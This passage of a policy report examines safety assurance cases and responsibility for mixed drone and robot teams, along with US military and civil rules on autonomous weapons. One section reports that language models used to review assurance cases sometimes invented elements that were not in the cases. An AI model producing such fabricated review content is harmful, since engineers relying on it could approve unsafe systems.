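The other gap is scale, because the simulator reproduced a laboratory measuring only 4 metres by 4. One requirement allows the swarm to come within 2 metres of people up to 10 times in 1,000 seconds. If each of 10,000 guests came that close to a robot just once, staying within the limit would take more than 11 days. The requirements are only examples, but this one shows why engineers can't take a whole-swarm limit written for a small event and apply it to a large one. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet worked through the whole process for any swarm.

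### Dividing the case into modules

Software engineers split large programs into modules with agreed interfaces, and the same idea could work for an assurance case. Each maker would write a module about its own machines and publish its claims and assumptions. The rescuers would rely on those claims in their own module about the team.

Rules that every machine follows reduce the number of claims needed. For example, all the machines might have to measure height from the same reference point, turn right to avoid a head-on collision, use the same message format and stay within a fixed share of the radio channel. Each maker could then show that its own variants follow these four rules. This would take 36 claims and replace the 180 about pairings, reducing the total from 216 to 72.

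The rescuers would still have to argue that the four rules are enough, and that argument involves all the difficult questions. A dozen drones could follow every rule and still crowd over one roof. The rules also cover only the problems that the engineers foresee, and nobody would have written one about the radio channel without first realising that both fleets used it.

Modules can also keep evidence confidential. An independent assessor could read the drone maker's test logs and confirm that they support its claims, without showing the logs to the rescuers or a rival maker. The assessor would need to know how the team will use the drones, though, or they may approve tests that don't apply to a flood.

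*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) mentions early work on modular certificates for small drones, with separate parts for the type of drone, the pilot and the flying conditions. These parts depend on one another, because a pilot who can handle a drone in a 10-knot wind may struggle in a 20-knot wind or when supervising nine other drones.

Designers can also keep unpredictable software out of the safety argument. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) puts a run-time monitor between a drone's flight controls and its swarm software. The monitor helps support claims about collisions, but a drone it keeps safe may still leave a river crossing unwatched.

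A simpler way to shrink the case is to allow fewer variants. With one software version for each type of machine, the flood team has 3 variants and 6 pairings, which need only 36 claims even without common rules. But the rescuers couldn't try an update on two drones first, because the team would then be flying two versions. They could write a temporary extension to the case for the trial and delete it afterwards.

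### Templates for similar teams

Flood teams in different towns will make many of the same arguments, so engineers could write the shared structure once and leave blanks for the river, the machines and the staff. Lee and colleagues offer templates and reusable arguments for AI systems, including one for systems that change after release. Participants at the British workshop discussed reference cases that different industries could adapt.

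Templates save time and stop people from forgetting familiar hazards, but they can also lead people to miss unfamiliar ones. Suppose a template is written for a team whose drones measure height with a laser. It covers fog, which can block the laser, but not air pressure. A second team, whose drones use pressure sensors, could fill in every blank correctly and never consider that a storm's drop in air pressure could make all its drones descend together. Engineers therefore need to compare the new team with the one the template was written for before they use it.

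### Cases that update themselves

A case could also draw on data from the field. In the framework that Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues propose, a label can link each claim to a monitor on the robot. If confidence in a claim drops below a threshold, such as 95%, software reopens the claim for review. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then prioritize them by how critical each one is and how much new evidence would cost.

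So far the researchers have built only the part that works before deployment, using the example of one robot inspecting a nuclear store. A model checker calculates the probability that the robot will complete its patrol or run into trouble. When the results change, software rewrites the matching parts of the GSN diagram. Engineers still have to connect the results of a second verification tool by hand.

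Linking proofs to the argument in this way prevents a case from citing a result that no longer holds, but it doesn't show that the model matches the robot. The example also avoids the hardest part of assuring a mixed team, because the robot ignores its operator whenever radiation is high. That simplifies the proof, but the flood team can't ignore its operators during a surge.

A self-updating case would save work but also create it. If each of the 216 claims reopened once a month, engineers would have about seven to deal with every day. Reopening a claim also can't help a vehicle that is already in the ford. That vehicle needs a run-time certificate or a fallback. A self-updating case would help most between missions, when the rescuers decide whether to send the team out again.

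### Recording the doubts

The methods so far help people write down why a system is safe. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". For Goal 3, a defeater might be that the drone leaves to recharge before the vehicle is out of the water.

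There is some evidence that looking for defeaters works. Twelve of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed had done it. One came from an organisation that had written a safety case for every release of its product. The first time its engineers looked for defeaters systematically, they found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, roughly 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's account, but it suggests that an experienced team can overlook a lot when it only collects support for its claims.

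Interviewees also found it hard to know when to stop looking for doubts. Some methods count how many doubts engineers have resolved, such as 18 out of 20. A team could raise that score by inventing doubts that are easy to resolve, or lower it by searching more thoroughly and finding difficult ones.

Engineers also need to remember what they decided. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard card for each defeater. It records who raised the doubt, when and why, which part of the system it affects, how the engineers dealt with it and what risk remains. It also lists what should prompt them to reconsider the doubt, such as a new battery for the recharging drone. The researchers tried the cards on two systems but haven't yet tested whether they help other people.

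The cards make the case larger. With three defeaters for each of its 216 claims, the flood team would have 648 cards. Barrett and colleagues suggest dealing first with the doubts that are most likely to be right, would do the most damage to the argument and take the least effort to resolve.

### Can language models do the work?

Language models can write and read far more text than any safety team, so researchers have tested them on both drafting and reviewing.

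*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared assurance cases drafted by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with human-written cases from two collections. The drafts recovered 99% of the human-written elements in one collection and 75% in the other. The links between elements matched much less closely, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Even the figures for elements may be too high, because the matching formula sets no minimum similarity and the average similarity of the texts was only about 0.04 and 0.1.

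Links matter because they show which evidence supports which claim. A draft for the flood search might contain all the right claims and evidence, but use the radio trials to support the claim about operators.

A newer system searches a company's own documents as it writes. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, used it to draft 70 cases about the cybersecurity of a wildfire monitor. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the drafts, 307, or 86%, referred to a source. The 49 that didn't could be useful as a list of missing documents. The researchers counted the references but didn't check whether the evidence was correct. The model ran on local computers, which would suit makers who don't want to send their test logs to another company.

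The same researchers trained a second model to judge whether one statement in a case supports another. It was right 88% of the time, but the test had no more than 30 examples. The wildfire monitor's product owner rated the model's explanations an average of 3.06 out of 5.

Reviewing is at least as hard. Yu and colleagues had four models from 2024 and 2025 produce 960 reviews of four human-written cases. Some reviews were useful, such as one by DeepSeek-R1 which pointed out that the case for a medical pump gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. But all four models sometimes made things up, such as elements that weren't in the case. Their scores also barely agreed, with agreement ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

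Human experts don't agree much either. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters written by a language model. The experts' agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on a similar scale, depending on which part of the defeater they were rating. Software trained to predict the ratings scored 0.84 out of 1, but the researchers had trained it on defeaters that the experts agreed about, which are probably easier to judge.

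The models in these experiments are now well behind the best, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes with links. But when drafting is fast, review becomes the bottleneck. If a model writes all 216 claims in an afternoon and an engineer takes half an hour to check each one, the review takes 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

### Paper safety

Critics argue that a case can be worse than useless. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report that Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA and is one of the best-known critics, has suggested that safety cases may do harm even if cost is not a concern. One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that vehicles can cross the ford safely will naturally collect successful crossings. Andrew Rae, in a 2014 thread with Peter Ladkin on a mailing list for safety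 engineers, summarised Leveson's concern that regulators may start to think like the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them.

The other complaint is about paperwork. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes organisations where employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Its example is a British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and criticised a "culture of paper safety".

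Habli and colleagues reply that some of the criticism rests on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also point out that people could ask of any safety activity whether it works and is worth the cost.

Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message on the list, describes companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. Its writer saw no sign of a systematic bias. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements. If assessors were equally biased under both systems, comparing the systems wouldn't reveal the bias.

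The size of a team's case strengthens the critics' argument. Yu and colleagues note that reviewers who face hundreds of pages may check how a case is presented instead of whether its reasoning holds. The flood team gets new software every month, and each update takes three weeks to check, so its reviewers would be under pressure to confirm only that every claim has a document attached.

Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose only job is to find flaws. The rescuers could give an independent engineer a week to work out how a vehicle could end up in deep water even though every document is in order. That engineer might begin with the relay drone, which Goal 3 depends on but which is missing from the case.

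## Who answers for the team, and what do the rules require?

Suppose reviewers miss a flaw in the flood team's assurance case, and two drones from different makers collide over a street and injure somebody. One drone turned left to avoid the other, which turned right, so both moved to the same side. They detected each other at 100 metres while closing at 20 metres per second. The operator, who was supervising eight other machines, had 5 seconds to intervene. A commander at the control centre had approved the mission after seeing sound evidence about each drone.

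Each maker can show that its drone met its specification. The operator had almost no chance of preventing the collision, and the commander had no obvious reason to doubt the evidence. Investigators who look only for a broken part or a careless person may conclude that nobody was responsible.

The town could insure the whole team to make sure the injured person receives compensation, but insurance wouldn't make the two turning rules compatible. Someone needed to be responsible for comparing the rules before the drones flew.

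### Dividing up the work in advance

The rescuers could assign that job, and the others, before the first mission:

| Role | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whether its machine behaves as documented | Information about how the team will use the machine |
| Integrator | How the machines and people work together | Technical details from every maker, and the power to reject a machine |
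| Fleet owner | Which machines and software versions go out, and how many people supervise them | Accurate records, and the power to ground the fleet |
| Operator | Decisions that arrive with enough time and information | A manageable workload, and the right to refuse more machines |
| Commander | The choice of mission and its limits | A frank account of what the team can't do |
| Certifier | Whether the evidence supports the planned use | Independence, and access to the makers' test logs |

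Investigators of the collision would start with the integrator, whose job included comparing the turning rules. If a maker had given the integrator the wrong rule, responsibility would shift to that maker. If the integrator had warned the fleet owner and the owner had flown both makes together anyway, responsibility would shift to the owner.

The last column matters because no one can carry out a duty without the power to do so. Neogi and colleagues' authority–responsibility mismatch would arise if the operator had to answer for every collision but couldn't refuse an eleventh machine.

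Some gaps would remain. A town that buys drones from two makers and flies them together becomes the integrator, perhaps without realising it. If a neighbouring town lends six more drones during a surge, the certifier won't have assessed the enlarged team, so somebody on duty needs the authority to refuse them.

Contracts can also move a risk to people who can't control it. For example, Baidu's new terms of service make robotaxi passengers accept the risk of network faults. California instead fines companies whose vehicles block emergency vehicles for too long, which gives them a reason to prevent interaction failures even when no single part is at fault.

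### The Pentagon's directive

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. Both must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

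Parts of the directive apply well to teams. It requires testing to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Its definition of failure includes faulty interaction between people and machines and degraded communications, so a system can count as having failed even if every component works.

The directive regulates weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. An unarmed scout drone therefore needs no senior review of its own, even if it could send the wrong position to another maker's armed drone. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. That list doesn't include going from 4 drones to 40 or adding a drone from another maker, although either could cause one of the listed changes.

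The directive also sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the commander's limits must stop or request more input from the operator. If many drones send requests at once, they have to queue, as robotaxis do.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can, without official knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. That rule would help a fleet owner, because a maker couldn't quietly change which way the fleet's drones turn.

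*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. People tend to apply the present definition to a drone or a missile, but an orchestrator may choose the target and assign a drone to hit it. Each drone maker also supplies its own command software, which works only with that maker's drones.

CSIS is right that a review of each drone could miss a decision made by the orchestrator. But its approach would include any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might extend to a program that only updates maps. Senior officials couldn't examine all of those agents closely. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* would keep the existing categories and clarify how they apply, including to AI that plans an attack before anybody aims a weapon.

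### An older safety standard

The directive relies on MIL-STD-882E, the military's 2012 standard for system safety. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and the greater the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. This process leaves a clear record of who accepted a known risk, but it doesn't cover a hazard that nobody listed, such as incompatible turning rules.

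CRUSER criticises the standard for not making clear who is responsible for the behaviour of a human-machine team. It warns that commanders who must answer for behaviour they can't trust will avoid even advanced machines. CRUSER's summary is too short to include a worked example of the problem, and the standard does offer an optional analysis of hazards that arise between connected systems. A programme that chose that analysis might well have found the turning conflict.

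The criticism is stronger on operator capacity. The standard grades software partly by how much control it has and whether anything can intervene before an accident. A drone's software might get a less demanding grade because an operator has time to stop it. If that operator is also watching nine other machines, the grade may be wrong, even though the drone hasn't changed. CRUSER hopes its research will improve the next version, MIL-STD-882F.

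### What Congress has proposed

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions, although this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

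Part of the draft comes from a separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate in June. Kelly's bill comes closest to testing the team as a whole. It would require public test standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. It would also require operators to train for certification in human-machine teaming and retrain after software updates.

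The manual control requirement in Kelly's bill fits a single weapon better than a team. Under the bill, people should be able to take over an autonomous system when an enemy jams or deceives it, where appropriate to the design. An operator with 24 jammed drones can fly perhaps one by hand, and only if the link to it still works.

Kelly's bill would also require records of targeting data, the system's reasoning and the operator's actions. Investigators of a mixed team would need those records to use synchronized clocks. If one drone turned half a second before another but their clocks differed by 2 seconds, the logs could show the turns in the wrong order.

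Both texts would create a central store of incident reports, including near misses. The store could be especially useful for interaction failures. If five units each see two unexplained near misses, each may dismiss them as bad luck, but an analyst who sees all ten can check whether the same two makes were involved. Kelly's version would follow the model of aviation safety reporting and let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal. The House Armed Services Committee's draft included its own AI incident-reporting programme.

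These provisions may change or fail to pass. The House version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own policy and leaves it more discretion. The legislation tracker Legis1 reported that the House had passed its bill but the Senate had not begun its floor debate. A vote to move towards that debate failed 50–46 on 14 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

The Pentagon is creating an organisation that could act as both fleet owner and integrator. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by October 2027. A single owner would make it easier to settle who compares the turning rules. But the command's mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces rapidly, so somebody outside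 it should decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### Civil rules

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. A company with a permit could have up to 100 drones active at once for deliveries, or 25 for work such as surveying. Larger operations would need a certificate and face closer oversight. A final rule could change these figures. The 24 drones in the flood search would fit under the lower limit. But the limit applies to the permit holder's fleet, so the rescuers couldn't use it to decide whether 24 drones need three operators or ten.

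UL 4600, a voluntary standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires an assurance case that covers a product's whole life. If products from several makers work together, somebody still has to write the case for the combination.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes cooperation, in which an AI system helps a person according to a fixed division of tasks, from collaboration, in which the two pursue a shared goal and adjust as they go. Designers of collaborative systems have to help the person and the AI system share an understanding of the situation. This requirement works for a pilot with a software co-pilot but is much harder to apply to an operator who shares some of that understanding with each of ten machines.

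China's regulators responded to the Wuhan stoppage by suspending new permits across the industry, starting in April 2026. The suspension, which has since ended, held back every company's expansion, but it couldn't by itself change how cars already on the road would react to the same failure. The new national standard isn't yet in force.

| Rule or proposal | Different makers | Hazards from interaction | Operator capacity |
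|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No separate requirement | Tests must look for emergent behaviour | Judgment must be "appropriate", with no number |
| Senate defence bill | A proposed robotics command would handle interoperability | Incident and near-miss reports | Operators must be able to supervise and stop weapons |
| MIL-STD-882E | Optional analysis of connected systems | Covered by the same optional analysis | Considers whether intervention is possible, with no number |
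| US drone proposal | Shared data services keep companies' flights apart | Conflicts in the air | Limits the fleet under a permit |
| UL 4600 | Parts from different suppliers within one product | Mainly one product and its surroundings | Considers people's part in safety, with no number |
| European AI guidance | Not its focus | Coordination between a person and an AI system | Shared awareness, with no number |
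| China's robotaxi rules | Not their focus | A safe manoeuvre when communication or remote help fails | Regulators have relaxed an earlier ratio of about one person to three cars |

None of them would clearly have required anyone to compare the two drones' turning rules and check that the operator had time to step in. The US drone proposal might have kept the drones' planned routes apart, but it doesn't cover the ground vehicles.

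### One person's judgment, many weapons

A typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS. At that rate, 100 drones would need 300 to 600 people. If one commander directs all 100 drones, most of those people's separate judgments are lost, and governments disagree about what should replace them.

The US standard is deliberately flexible. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the right level of human judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. The Cove, an Australian Army education site, notes that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

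People who favour flexibility can argue that a commander exercises judgment over the whole group by choosing the target, the area, the time and the conditions for stopping. Separate approvals may also be impossible, because nobody can consider each of 30 missiles due to arrive within 20 seconds. Even Kelly's bill would allow autonomous defences against incoming threats as long as the design includes human supervision.

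A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. The directive, however, sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so it does not require a human in the loop for each attack.

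Critics doubt that approving a group attack amounts to a judgment about each person it might kill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Senator Ruben Gallego fears that taking people out of the decision would make killing easier, and therefore war more likely. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, worries less about the revision because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but he still wants Congress to write the human role into law.

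Requiring a commander to approve every target would keep a human in the loop, but it wouldn't necessarily satisfy the critics, because the commander might not have time to exercise much judgment. If each of 100 drones finds a possible target every 10 minutes, the commander has 6 seconds for each decision and no time for anything else.

A group order can involve more thought, provided the facts behind it are still true when the drones act. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation that was spotted from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander would answer for an unlawful attack if they did. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank could have travelled 10 kilometres in any direction, so the search area could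 exceed 300 square kilometres and contain vehicles the commander never considered.

A commander's approval for a group of drones to attack should expire. A rule could require every group order to state an area, a time limit, a maximum number of attacks and the changes after which the drones must request approval again. The military would also have to test whether the commander can respond when many drones request decisions at once, since a limit on drones per commander based on quiet periods would be too high. If a commander has only 6 seconds per decision, whoever set the number of drones per commander should share responsibility for the mistakes.

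International rules may eventually address this. Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, but progress has been slow, partly because they disagree about how to define the weapons, according to Just Security. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Governments could settle on a phrase such as "meaningful human control" without saying how much time and information a person needs for each decision. Two countries could then accept the same text while one assigns 5 weapons to an operator and the other assigns 500.
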